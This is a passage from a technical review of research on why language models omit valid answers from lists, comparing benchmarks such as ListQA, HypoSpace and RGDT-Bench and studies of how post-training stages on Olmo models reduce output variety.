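| Gemma 4 31B | 16.0 | 18.7 | 80.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 3.3 | – | 37.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 60.7 | – |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scores highest when answering from memory, followed by Gemini 3 Flash with 56.4. Neither can run without reasoning, so it is unclear how much of their lead over the other models comes from reasoning. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran tested eight models with and without reasoning, and it raised their scores by 2.7 to 9.2 points.

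The low scores reflect wrong items as much as missing ones. Under simple text matching, Claude Opus 4.6 without reasoning had a recall of 40.2% and a precision of 45.6%, so more than half of the items it listed did not match the answer key. If its only problem had been stopping too early, its precision would have been high.

Some lists are also too short. The prompt specified that every answer has between three and ten items, yet GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning listed fewer than three for 14.0% of the questions. With reasoning, that share rose to 21.7% for GPT-5.4 mini but fell from 29.0% to 11.8% for Gemma 4 31B. Some of these short lists may be cautious, since a model that can recall only two items has good reason to stop there rather than invent a third.

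The number of items required made little difference to scores. Scores were typically one to three points lower on questions with four or more items than on those with exactly three, and they stayed fairly stable between four and eight items. If models had a strong habit of stopping after the first answer or two, scores should fall further as lists get longer. But this range is narrow, and the results might differ for lists of fifty items.

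Supplying the Wikipedia page behind the question raised scores by 34 to 65 points. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran conclude that recalling the facts is the main bottleneck. The size of the gain supports this, but the page both provides facts the model may never have learned and lists all the candidates in a table, so the model no longer has to generate them one by one. A model that had learned every fact but could not retrieve them all would improve just as much.

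Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeBerg*, found similarly low scores on sets with fixed membership, such as the 88 constellations that the International Astronomical Union recognises. They wrote 1,183 listing questions and took the answers from scientific databases, textbooks, official documents and, for stable lists, Wikipedia. They left out disputed topics, so their answer keys should have few gaps. The sets have 5 to 161 members, with a median of 12.

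The F1 scores of eleven open models ranged from 5.3 for Qwen3.5-0.8B to 36.9 for Llama 3.3 70B. Size does not explain the order very well. Qwen3.5-27B has almost seven times as many parameters as Gemma 3 4B but scored lower, at 12.2 compared with 16.5. Stored knowledge alone probably doesn't explain this, and differences in how the models respond to a listing prompt may contribute. Zhang and colleagues did not run the listing test on commercial models.

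The same paper also includes multiple-choice questions that require reasoning over a whole set, such as sorting the constellations into groups and comparing the groups' sizes. Giving the models the complete set helped little unless they were also asked to reason step by step. The complete set alone raised average accuracy from 31.9% to 33.9%, and step-by-step reasoning alone had about the same effect, but the two together raised it to 46.8%.

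### Facts with more than one documented account

Some questions have more than one answer because sources disagree. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recall each documented account of a fact. They started from web pages that a standard quality filter for training data had rejected, because such pages often contain rare facts, and used a language model to find pairs that contradicted each other. Another model turned the contradictions into questions. An AI agent then searched for independent support for each account, and human reviewers checked the evidence. These checks left 1,094 of the 8,254 candidate questions.

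The question does not mention that sources disagree. A model may be asked, for example, what birth date was reported for Mother Teresa, for whom the sources give both 26 and 27 August 1910. But every model was instructed to state all the values it recalls if reputable sources differ, and to give just one if it knows only one. Answers could be up to three sentences long, which is enough for two dates.

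A response counts as complete if it contains every account in the key and nothing that contradicts them. It is partial if it contains some of the accounts, and failed if it contains none or endorses a wrong answer.

| Model | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.0% | 52.2% | 2.8% |
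| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 5.4% |

These models' answers almost always showed some knowledge of the fact, and nearly all their failures were omissions. A conventional benchmark that accepts either account would have scored Kimi K3 at about 98%.

Pan and colleagues also counted a question as complete if at least one of the 32 configurations they tested gave every account. This raised the share of complete questions to 81.2%, leaving 206 that no model answered completely. The pooled figure shows that most of the accounts can be given by at least one current model, but not that any single model can give them all.

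Some omissions in this test do not hurt the user. In one question that all the models failed, sources give either 78 or 80 votes in favour of a New Zealand marriage bill, and Pan and colleagues describe the case as a corrected vote tally. In another, one website gives 14 January 2011 as the European release date of a video game, and another gives 11 January for "the west". A model that gives only the corrected or more specific figure gets partial credit, but many readers would prefer its answer. The 52.4% therefore measures how often the best model reports a known disagreement, and the shortfall probably overstates how often the model leaves out something useful.

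Reasoning made some models' answers much more complete. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of complete answers by 14 points, so on many questions the model could give both accounts but left one out when it answered more directly. In the smallest models, reasoning sometimes made answers less complete. Qwen3.5-4B gave both reported dates of Marilyn Monroe's death, 4 and 5 August 1962, when it answered without reasoning, but with reasoning it gave only 5 August and added that no reputable source reports a different date.

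The analysis also suggests that pretraining may contribute to incomplete answers. Pan and colleagues counted how many documents in their web collection support each account. A one-standard-deviation increase in support for the less common account was associated with a 15-point increase in complete answers. The same increase for the more common account was associated with a 14-point increase in partial answers. Most of these models' training data are secret, so the collection is only a proxy for them. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if models omit an account because it was rare in their pretraining data, regardless of post-training.

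### Hypotheses that fit the same observations

The prompts in the HypoSpace benchmark contain everything a model needs, so missing facts cannot explain incomplete answers. Chen and colleagues use three kinds of puzzle. In the first, the prompt describes what happens when individual parts of a system are disturbed, and the model proposes diagrams of which part affects which. In the second, the prompt shows a structure of blocks from above, and the model proposes how high each stack might be. In the third, the model proposes logical formulas that link the traits of two parents to those of their offspring. A program generates the answer keys, which contain every hypothesis that fits the observations.

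A model makes as many proposals as there are valid hypotheses, so it would find them all if every proposal were valid and new. Chen and colleagues define a model's recovery rate as the share of valid hypotheses it finds.

| Puzzle | Valid hypotheses | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 27 | 98.8% | 95.1% | 99.8% |
| Blocks | 125 | 75.2% | 64.8% | 79.2% |
| Cause and effect, six parts | Fewer than 160 | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.8% |
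| Cause and effect, larger test | 160 | 71.2% | 72.4% | 57.7% |
| Formulas, hardest level | Varies | 48.0% | 47.4% | 36.5% |

On the smaller sets, these three models gave almost complete answers. GPT-5 and Grok 4 also recovered every hypothesis in a small case based on real data about yeast genes. This is clear evidence that tuned models can produce full sets of answers. With 125 or 160 valid hypotheses, the models still proposed only valid ones, but they repeated themselves and recovered a much smaller share.

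It matters here whether a model can see its earlier proposals. Chen and colleagues describe the procedure in two ways, once as independent samples from a fixed prompt and once as a series of steps in which the model receives the history. The scores fit only the second description. If 27 hypotheses are equally likely on every attempt, 27 independent attempts find on average

$$1-\left(\tfrac{26}{27}\right)^{27} \approx 64\%$$

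of them, and any other distribution does worse. GPT-5 found 98.8%. In the larger cause-and-effect test the limit is 63%, and both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded it. These models must have had access to their earlier proposals, so the bound on what independent sampling can find does not apply to them. Their repetitions are then closer to the mistakes of someone writing a long list, who loses track of what is already on it. About 29% of GPT-5's proposals in that test were duplicates.

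At the hardest level of the formula puzzles, none of the seven models tested recovered any valid formulas with four or five logical operators, while GPT-5 recovered 68% of those with three or fewer. Prompting for formulas of one exact length at a time helped four of the models find some of the long ones. Grok 4 found 17% of them, so it could evidently write such formulas but did not do so without this prompting. The same method lowered the overall recovery of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because they made fewer attempts at the short formulas they were good at. Tripling the number of attempts without this guidance did not reliably help.

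Chen and colleagues also examined why models stop listing answers. They gave three models a single observation that 40 formulas could explain and asked for hypotheses with explanations. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 23 formulas, Grok 4 found 22 and GPT-4o found 9. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 wrote that they had given enough or that the possibilities were endless, while GPT-4o claimed to have covered everything. These results come from only one puzzle, and the study classified the reasons for stopping by keywords in the models' explanations, which may not reflect the real cause. All the models in the study came out in 2024 or 2025.

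### Correct decisions with incomplete reasons

An answer can also be right while the reasons for it are incomplete. In *RGDT-Bench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models written rules and the facts of a case, and asked for a decision with a justification. The cases involve policies, contracts, government regulations and basketball transactions. The benchmark has 904 prompts, and six models from the Qwen, gpt-oss and DeepSeek families answered each prompt 16 times.

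Each case has a reference that lists the conditions the tested model must assess and the relevant rules and evidence. A language model extracts the claims from a response, and a program compares them with the reference. Three experts reviewed a sample of the results and agreed with the automatic label for 87% of the responses.

On average, 40.2% of correct decisions had an incomplete justification, ranging from 24.8% to 76.7% across the six models. The larger model in each family did better than the smaller one. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, two responses correctly reject an insurance claim. One cites a missed deadline, although the deadline had been waived. The other accounts for the waiver and rejects the claim because the policy does not cover the loss.

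The benchmark marks a justification as incomplete if it omits reasons or gives reasons that contradict the reference, as in the deadline example. It may also mark a logically sufficient justification as incomplete. For example, if a claim must meet three conditions and fails the first, a model can correctly reject it without discussing the other two. The share of correct decisions that lack a sufficient argument must therefore be lower than 40.2%.

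During training, a verifier that checks only the decision would reward all of these responses equally. Asking another model to spot the gaps would not easily fix this. Zhao and colleagues tested eighteen existing evaluators, including language models given explicit instructions on what counts as complete. Given a complete and an incomplete justification for correct decisions, the best evaluator would rate the complete one higher about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

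### Why the scores do not identify a cause

A low recall score on its own is equally consistent with missing facts, the difficulty of writing a list, and habits from post-training. Experiments that change the conditions narrow this down a little. On ListQA, supplying the source page removes most of the errors, so the main cause there is most likely a lack of accessible facts. HypoSpace requires no outside facts, and the models still miss many valid answers, so poor search or poor tracking must also contribute. But post-training could have made a model better or worse at searching, tracking and stopping, and a score for the finished model cannot separate that effect from the difficulty of the task. Separating them requires testing the model on the same questions before and after tuning, which Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran also did for some of the models on ListQA.

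## Experiments that separate knowing the answers from listing them

A model that leaves a valid answer off a list may still recognise it when asked about it directly. Researchers test this by keeping the model and the question fixed and changing only the form of the response. If a model recognises answers it fails to list, missing knowledge cannot fully explain the omissions.

### Judging words and listing them

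In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (August 2026), Chen and colleagues, a different team from the one behind HypoSpace, had models do the same task in two ways: judge candidates one at a time with a yes or no, and list every candidate that qualifies. They mainly tested post-trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and did not let them reason before answering.

Each of 240 word puzzles gives the model fifteen English words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter" or "ends with the letter s". A program applies the rule to the words, so the answer key is complete. A second set of puzzles uses integers and rules such as "divisible by 3". For the other two tasks, the researchers ran computer programs to determine which were correct, and took valid synonyms from WordNet, an electronic dictionary.

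For example, suppose the words are apple, river, balloon, stone, coffee, garden, window, letter, silver, hammer, planet, bottle, orange, market and pencil. Six of them have a double letter: apple, balloon, coffee, letter, hammer and bottle. If a model lists apple, coffee, letter and silver, three of its four words are right, so its precision is 0.75. It has found three of the six valid words, so its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.6. Now suppose the same model is asked a separate yes-or-no question about each of the fifteen words, and it says yes to all six valid words but also to silver and planet. Its recall is 1, its precision is 0.75 and its F1 is 0.86.

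The table gives the F1 scores and also includes a third version of the word task, in which the model writes the rule as a short program.

| Parameters | Words, judging | Words, listing | Words, rule as code | Numbers, judging | Numbers, listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.599 | 0.259 | 0.999 | 0.936 | 0.660 |
| 7 billion | 0.657 | 0.405 | 0.978 | 1.000 | 0.699 |
| 14 billion | 0.761 | 0.475 | 0.999 | 0.978 | 0.760 |
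| 72 billion | 0.769 | 0.483 | not run | 1.000 | 0.787 |

On the word puzzles, judging scores rise from 0.60 to 0.77 as models get larger, and listing scores rise from 0.26 to 0.48. The gap between the two scores shrinks from 0.34 in the smallest model to 0.25 in the second smallest, then settles at about 0.29 in the larger models.

The number puzzles are the stronger evidence. Language models read words as tokens rather than letters, so even the largest one sometimes misjudges a spelling rule. But two of the models judged every number correctly and still scored only 0.70 and 0.79 when they had to list the ones that fit, even though all the candidates were in the prompt.

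The gap in recall on the word puzzles is even larger than the gap in F1. When they judged one word at a time, the 7-, 14- and 72-billion-parameter models accepted 95–98% of the valid words, so most of their errors were accepting invalid words. A single list from each model, sampled with some randomness, contained only 38%, 59% and 54% of the valid words, respectively. Sixteen such lists together contained 71%, 80% and 84%, so many of the words missing from one list appeared in another.

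Model size and prompt wording affect listing scores, but neither removes the gap between listing and judging. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 scored 0.439 on listing words, higher than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, so the models' design or training must also affect listing. Across four wordings of the listing prompt, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored between 0.460 and 0.572, well below its 0.761 for judging.

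The synonym task shows the same pattern. At 72 billion parameters, the model scored 0.786 on judging, while its lists contained 58% of the valid words. This result is harder to interpret because WordNet, which defines the valid words, is incomplete. For "something that serves as a model or a basis for making copies", it accepts only archetype, original and pilot. The 14-billion-parameter model wrongly left out pilot, but it also lost points for listing prototype and template, which many readers would accept.

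### Writing the rule instead of the list

Chen and colleagues asked models to write a Python function that accepts exactly the right words, then ran each function on the fifteen words. Even the smallest model scored 0.999 this way, compared with 0.259 when it wrote the list itself.

This rules out the explanation that the small models misunderstood the request. It doesn't show that they knew which words qualified, because Python checked the letters for them. The prompt also stated the rule, so the models only had to translate it into code. Someone who wants every diagnosis that fits a set of symptoms has no such rule to give. When a short rule exists, asking for code is an easy way to get a complete list.

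### How a list is written from left to right

A model writes a list from left to right, so each item and the decision to stop depend on what it has already written, and it cannot go back to insert an item it skipped.

Even a small tendency to stop adds up. Suppose that a model knows six valid answers, never writes a wrong one, and continues after each item with a probability of 90%. It completes the list $0.9^5 = 59\%$ of the time, and its average recall is

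$$\frac{1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^5}{6} \approx 78\%.$$

With thirty valid answers and the same 90% chance of continuing after each one, average recall drops to 32%. A real model's chance of continuing changes as the list grows, and a good model would keep it near 100% until no valid answers were left.

Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, examined how two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, internally choose the next item in a list. They asked for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor, and analyzed only the cases in which all three answers were correct. At each step, the models' middle layers carried information about the subject, such as the country, to the position where the next token would appear. Later layers raised the scores of all three answers, including any already in the list. The last few layers lowered the scores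 of answers already given.

If longer lists work the same way, the model may raise the score of an answer it leaves out, but still score another item or the end of the response higher. But Yan and Jia did not examine omitted answers, and their prompts always asked for three answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a model determines that a list is complete.

Chen and colleagues come closer to testing this decision. They asked models to label each of the fifteen words yes or no in a single response, so the models could not choose when to stop.

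| Parameters | Free list | All words labelled in one response | One question per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.405 | 0.471 | 0.646 |
| 14 billion | 0.475 | 0.590 | 0.734 |
| 72 billion | 0.483 | 0.714 | 0.718 |

The largest model did about as well when it labelled every word in one response as when it answered fifteen separate questions. It did badly only when it had to list just the words that qualified, possibly because labelling makes it address each word explicitly, whereas in a free list it can skip a valid word without leaving any sign.

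The smaller models have other problems too. In a similar test with a checkbox for each word, the models with 3 to 14 billion parameters scored 0.02 to 0.13 higher than with a free list, but still 0.23 to 0.30 below their judging scores. The smallest model often failed to copy words correctly, as 42% of the words in its free lists were not among the fifteen.

Stopping too early doesn't seem to be the main problem for these models. In one run, the tuned 7-billion model listed 5.5 words on average, when an average of 4.9 valid words existed, but it scored only 0.417 because it listed many wrong words in place of valid ones. Stopping early is one way a list can fail, and this experiment doesn't show how often it happens in longer lists.

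### What reasoning before answering changes

All the scores so far come from models that had to answer immediately. Chen and colleagues also tested two commercial models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, with reasoning off and then with a low level of reasoning. In the programming task, a model writes tests from a description of what a program should do. The F1 score measures how well those tests separate correct programs from wrong ones. In judging, the model decides directly whether a given program is correct.

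| Task | Model | Reasoning | Listing or test-writing F1 | Judging F1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | GPT-5.1 | Off | 0.673 | 0.932 | 0.259 |
| Words | GPT-5.1 | On | 0.976 | 0.984 | 0.008 |
| Words | Claude Opus 4.8 | Off | 0.881 | 0.961 | 0.080 |
| Words | Claude Opus 4.8 | On | 0.964 | 0.999 | 0.035 |
| Tests | GPT-5.1 | Off | 0.558 | 0.867 | 0.309 |
| Tests | GPT-5.1 | On | 0.477 | 0.918 | 0.441 |
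| Tests | Claude Opus 4.8 | Off | 0.650 | 0.924 | 0.274 |
| Tests | Claude Opus 4.8 | On | 0.864 | 0.960 | 0.096 |

Reasoning almost eliminated GPT-5.1's gap on the word puzzles, probably because a model with room to reason can list the answers by judging each word in turn and then copying out those that passed.

On the programming task, reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.8 a great deal but did not help GPT-5.1, whose score fell, though with only 80 problems the drop could be due to chance. Writing tests differs from listing words because the model has to work out what the program should return in each case, and it often invents requirements. In one example, a program had to split a string into groups of parentheses. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote a test that required an error message for malformed input, which was not in the description, so its tests rejected the reference solution.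 More reasoning may give a model more opportunities to invent such requirements.

Post-training did not destroy GPT-5.1's ability to produce a complete set, since the model could do so with a little reasoning. It didn't use that ability when it answered at once. Single-answer training could still shape what a model does by default, which is a weaker version of the omission claim. Such a default can do plenty of harm because many users never change the reasoning setting. But post-training also teaches most models to reason at length, so the same process might cause some omissions and provide the means to avoid them.

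### Facts that models store but do not recall

The word puzzles put every candidate in the prompt. When a model has to recall answers from memory, it can also fail because it never learned a fact or cannot retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google Research and the Technion, separates these two causes for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

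They count a fact as encoded, or stored in the model, if the model can supply it in something like its original setting. For example, the model has to continue a Wikipedia passage that breaks off just before the name of the club where the band Oasis played its first gig. It can also pass by answering a direct question added to the passage. For the fact to count as known, the model must also answer four questions about it without the passage. Two ask, in different words, where Oasis played its first gig, and two ask which band played its first gig at that club. The model answers each question eight times and must usually get each one right.

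Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall about a quarter to a third of the facts without reasoning, and 11–12% with it. Reasoning helped models built for it recover 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly recalled, compared with at most 20% of those that were not encoded. This suggests that reasoning mostly helps models find facts they have stored rather than guess.

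The failures were concentrated in rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most popular pages and 94.5% of those from the least popular. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most popular pages, but only 63.3% of those from the least popular. Most models also did worse on reverse questions, except when the questions were multiple choice, which again shows that models could recognise answers they could not produce.

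Part of the gap between encoded and known facts comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds in either of two settings, but it counts as known only if the model passes all four questions. The passage also gives the model about a hundred words of context. Equally strict standards would narrow the gap, but the effect of reasoning and the difference between rare and popular facts would still need an explanation.

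Calderon and colleagues deliberately removed questions with more than one answer, so they did not test lists, but their findings suggest a plausible explanation for omissions. A web page about a little-known film may mention the award it won, while a request for all the winners of that award gives the award and asks for the films. Such a request combines the two conditions that made recall hardest, rare facts and reversed questions. This explanation would fit the results on ListQA, where supplying the source page removed most of the errors.

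*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning helps models recall facts that are otherwise practically out of reach, even when the question requires no logical steps. But when a model invents a fact while reasoning, its final answer is more likely to be wrong. For a list, this could mean that reasoning adds both correct answers that were missing and false ones.

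### An explicit procedure for finding every item

A developer can impose a search procedure on the model instead of relying on it to organise its own. Chen and Fleming (2026) built one called EVE, for extraction, validation and enumeration, which they describe in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*. They tried it on 100 patents describing technical systems, to find every way a system's control could become unsafe. The four models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Qwen VL-Max, all well behind the models of late 2026.

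In the first stage, the model answers up to four differently worded requests for the complete list of sensors or actuators in the document, and a program merges the lists. In the second, the model checks each candidate against the document up to four times, and a majority vote decides whether to keep it. This stage also merges different names for the same part.

| Procedure | Recall | Precision | F1 |
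|---|---|---|---|
| One request | 65.6% | 57.3% | 56.3% |
| Two requests, merged | 87.8% | 33.1% | 45.7% |
| Four requests, merged | 92.1% | 16.9% | 27.8% |
| Four requests and four checks | 81.4% | 73.8% | 73.5% |

Chen and Fleming report that the full procedure improves on a single request by 24% in recall, 29% in precision and 31% in F1. These are relative gains, each equal to about 16 or 17 percentage points. The 92% recall was measured before the checks, when five out of six candidates are wrong or duplicates. Checking removes most of these, but also some valid items.

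Chen and Fleming argue that omissions fall exponentially with the number of requests. If each request missed a given component 34.4% of the time, independently of the other requests, two requests would together miss $0.344^2 = 12\%$ of components and four would miss 1.4%. The actual figures were 12% and 8%. The second request helped as much as predicted, but further requests helped much less. This is probably because some components are hard to find however the request is worded.

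In the third stage, a program combines the components in a loop. Each unsafe action has one of four types, such as a command that comes at the wrong time, and follows a path that may start at a sensor, a controller or an actuator. With $N_S$ sensors, $N_C$ controllers and $N_A$ actuators, the number of cases is

$$4\,(N_A + N_C N_A + N_S N_C N_A).$$

A system with three sensors, one controller and three actuators has 60 cases. When Chen and Fleming asked the models to describe all the cases without the loop, the models gave an average of 4.0 per document, compared with 110.8 when the loop produced them. An unaided response can therefore fall far short of an exhaustive analysis. But the 28-fold increase in cases isn't a 28-fold improvement in recall, because the loop also produces cases from any components the model identified wrongly.

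This kind of procedure does not always work. Chen and colleagues had Qwen2.5 models write ten lists, merge them and filter the result with their own yes-or-no judgments, apparently on the synonym task. The final F1 scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.21, no better overall than the 0.17 to 0.23 for a single list. The merged lists contained at most 55% of the valid answers, and the models were poor at spotting mistakes in their own suggestions. EVE's models had a document to check their answers against, which may explain the difference.

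Asking a model to review a finished list has a similar weakness. In another test, GPT-5.1 was given the fifteen words, the rule and a draft answer, and could add or remove words. It removed planted wrong words 94% of the time and restored missing ones 64% of the time. But it also removed words from 64% of the drafts that were already correct and added words to 54% of them. It could clearly find wrong words, since it removed words much more often when the draft contained one, but the difference between 64% and 54% for additions could be chance.

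### How training changes the gap

None of these tests shows where the gap between judging and listing comes from. Chen and colleagues made one direct comparison, giving the base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B the same prompt. The base version scored 0.384 on listing words and the post-trained version scored 0.382. The gap therefore existed before post-training, at least in this model. This result is not evidence about other training recipes.

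In *The Future of Facts*, a controlled study, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) show that training can create such a gap. They invented 150 facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, and taught them to eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using supervised fine-tuning on ten sentences per fact. The models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. When training continued on unrelated facts, the models lost much of their ability to produce the answers but stayed better at recognising them.

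They then changed the answer to each question and trained the models only on the new answer. The models almost completely stopped giving the old answer, but still accepted both answers when asked about each separately. Training on only one of two valid answers might have a similar effect, with the model no longer giving the other answer but still accepting it. However, the old answer was supposed to be out of date, and Davidson and colleagues asked for only one answer. The models might have given both if asked for a full list.

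Post-training can also narrow the gap. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models do not by default reason in the best way for recalling facts, and that RLVR can improve this. If the same holds for lists, the effect of post-training depends on what it rewards, and a reward for recalling one fact may improve access to others.

These results show that models can often recognise or reconstruct answers that they leave out. None of the researchers compared a model trained on single answers with an otherwise identical one trained on complete sets, so the results don't show whether single-answer data caused the omissions.

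## Models compared before and after each stage of post-training

Researchers can use openly released checkpoints to see which training stage changed a model's answers, which they cannot learn from the finished model alone. But each stage changes both the data and the training method. For example, Olmo 3 Think went through SFT on about 2.3 million examples, DPO on 200,000 pairs and reinforcement learning on 105,000 prompts. If the model changes most during SFT, the cause could be the method, the content of the data or the amount of it.

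Most of these comparisons measure how much a model's responses vary when it answers the same prompt many times. Variation is different from completeness, since a model that gives the same full list every time has perfect recall but no variation.

### Where Olmo 3 loses variety

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, all descended from the same base model. The Think line learned from reasoning written by two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line learned from a broader mix of data that included answers from several GPT models. Both lines went through SFT, DPO and then RLVR. Six other checkpoints, called RL-Zero, skipped SFT and DPO and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

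Each model answered every prompt 16 times, on 15 tasks that included summaries, programs, mathematics problems, stories and questions on contested topics. The researchers removed any reasoning that came before the final answer. An embedding model then turned each answer into a vector $v_i$ that represents its meaning, and the researchers averaged the distance between all pairs of answers to the same prompt:

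$$D = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(v_i,v_j)\bigr), \qquad K = 16.$$

$D$ is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained after each stage, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

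SFT removed 62% of the variety in the Think line and 38% in the Instruct line. DPO removed little more from Think, which had already lost most of its variety, but took another 23 percentage points from Instruct. Both lines kept roughly a third of their original variety. By another measure, the base model gave the equivalent of about 3.4 distinct answers in 16 attempts, and the finished models gave about 1.8.

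On a story-writing task, Olmo 3 Think told similar stories in different words. A measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the finished model, while $D$ fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Readers could easily miss this kind of loss because no two responses look alike.

The loss of variety also doesn't depend on the model reasoning before it answers. When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models skip their reasoning, variety stayed about the same on nearly every task, although accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 32 points on harder geometry problems.

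OLMo 2, an earlier family from the same institute, shows a similar pattern. In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) sampled ten responses per prompt from each of its four stages. They measured variety by how poorly a separate base model predicted the tenth response when given the other nine, rather than by comparing vectors, and corrected the score so that gibberish wouldn't count as variety. On 150 general prompts, the score was 0.481 for the base model, 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after RLVR. SFT therefore accounts for about three quarters of the total drop and RLVR for under 3%. The stages ranked in the same order on a second set of 39 prompts, chosen because they allow many different answers.

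### Fewer wrong answers or fewer right ones

Some loss of variety is welcome because it comes from giving fewer wrong answers. A base model that gets half of its answers wrong will vary a lot, since there are many ways to be wrong. To distinguish this effect from a loss of variety among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues calculated $D$ twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once for all 16 responses and once for only the correct ones. The second calculation requires at least two correct responses to a prompt.

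Suppose, for example, that $D$ falls from 0.30 to 0.10 over all responses and from 0.20 to 0.08 over the correct ones. The total drop is 0.20, and a drop of 0.12 remains when only correct responses count, so 60% of the loss is a real narrowing and the rest comes from eliminating errors. These are the actual shares:

| Task | Share of the loss that is narrowing among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
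| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programs (HumanEval) | Under 10% |

The result depends heavily on the task, so a single average across tasks would be misleading. For programs, it also depends on the measure. Olmo 3 Think's correct HumanEval solutions were fairly similar in code structure, a similarity that the general-purpose embedding model may not detect.

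Every correct response to a GSM8K problem contains the same number, so correct responses can become less varied without any valid answers being lost. This narrowing does make repeated sampling less useful. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers improved the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Olmo 3 Think's by 0.4, partly because Olmo 3 Think already got 93% right in one attempt. None of the 15 tasks checks whether a response contains every valid answer.

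### Training data or reinforcement learning

In both OLMo families, the largest drop in variety comes before the reinforcement learning stage, which suggests that single-answer rewards are not the main cause. The most telling step is SFT in the Olmo 3 Instruct line. The table does not show that this SFT started from the Think model that had just been through SFT, rather than from the base model. Variety therefore fell to 38% in the first round of SFT and then rose to 62% in the second. The two rounds used the same method but different datasets, so the data probably explains the difference.

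Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the number of teachers matters, because two teachers with related training write similar answers and a model that copies them will reproduce that narrow range. The Think data included several completions per prompt for much of the mathematics and code, but this evidently did not prevent the narrowing. The explanation fits what cross-entropy rewards in theory, but the researchers did not test it by training a model on altered data. The second dataset also differed in other ways, since it left out the reasoning traces and added examples of function calls. The comparison shows that the loss of variety varies with the composition of the training data, which is weaker than the researchers' conclusion that the composition determines the loss.

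The data also seem to affect when variety disappears more than how much remains at the end. Think and Instruct took different paths but finished at 38% and 34%. Broader SFT data preserved variety that DPO then removed.

Reinforcement learning can also reduce variety. The RLVR stage reduced the Instruct line's variety only slightly on average, but on GSM8K it removed 37% of the base model's variety, the largest loss in any stage other than SFT. Among the RL-Zero models, those rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the variety on average, while those rewarded for programs that pass tests kept 88%.

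The 93% average for RL-Zero is also less reassuring given those models' accuracy. They solved 50–61% of the GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Olmo 3 Think. Training hardly improved the RL-Zero models, so it had little opportunity to reduce their variety. The results show that these runs preserved variety, but not that reinforcement learning would still do so if it raised accuracy as much as the full recipe did.

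The study is also limited as evidence about single-answer data, because it compares broad and narrow sources of answers without sorting the training questions by how many valid answers they have. A dataset drawn from twenty teachers could still record only one answer to each question.

### Lists before and after tuning

A few studies test lists directly. In an appendix to ListQA, the benchmark of lists recalled from memory, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran compared three models with their base versions. The table shows F1 scores and the share of questions for which the model listed fewer than three items, although every question has at least three answers.

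| Model | F1: base | F1: tuned | F1: tuned, with reasoning | Too short: base | Too short: tuned | Too short: tuned, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 9.1 | 16.0 | 18.7 | 3.6% | 29.0% | 11.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 4.9 | 8.3 | 11.4 | 6.3% | 11.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 8.6 | 13.4 | 18.2 | 10.2% | 20.2% | 0.7% |

Tuning raised F1 by more than half in all three pairs. This counts against the simplest version of the omission claim, that post-training makes a model worse at producing lists. The Qwen2.5-7B pair that Chen and colleagues tested on word puzzles also counts against it, because listing scores were almost identical before and after tuning. However, F1 could rise through better precision alone, so these results do not establish that the tuned models found more of the valid answers.

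Short lists, however, became more common in all three pairs, and eight times as common in Gemma 4 31B, so a model can get better at listing overall and still stop early more often. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran suggest that tuning may make models more conservative, so that they sometimes stop below the minimum length.

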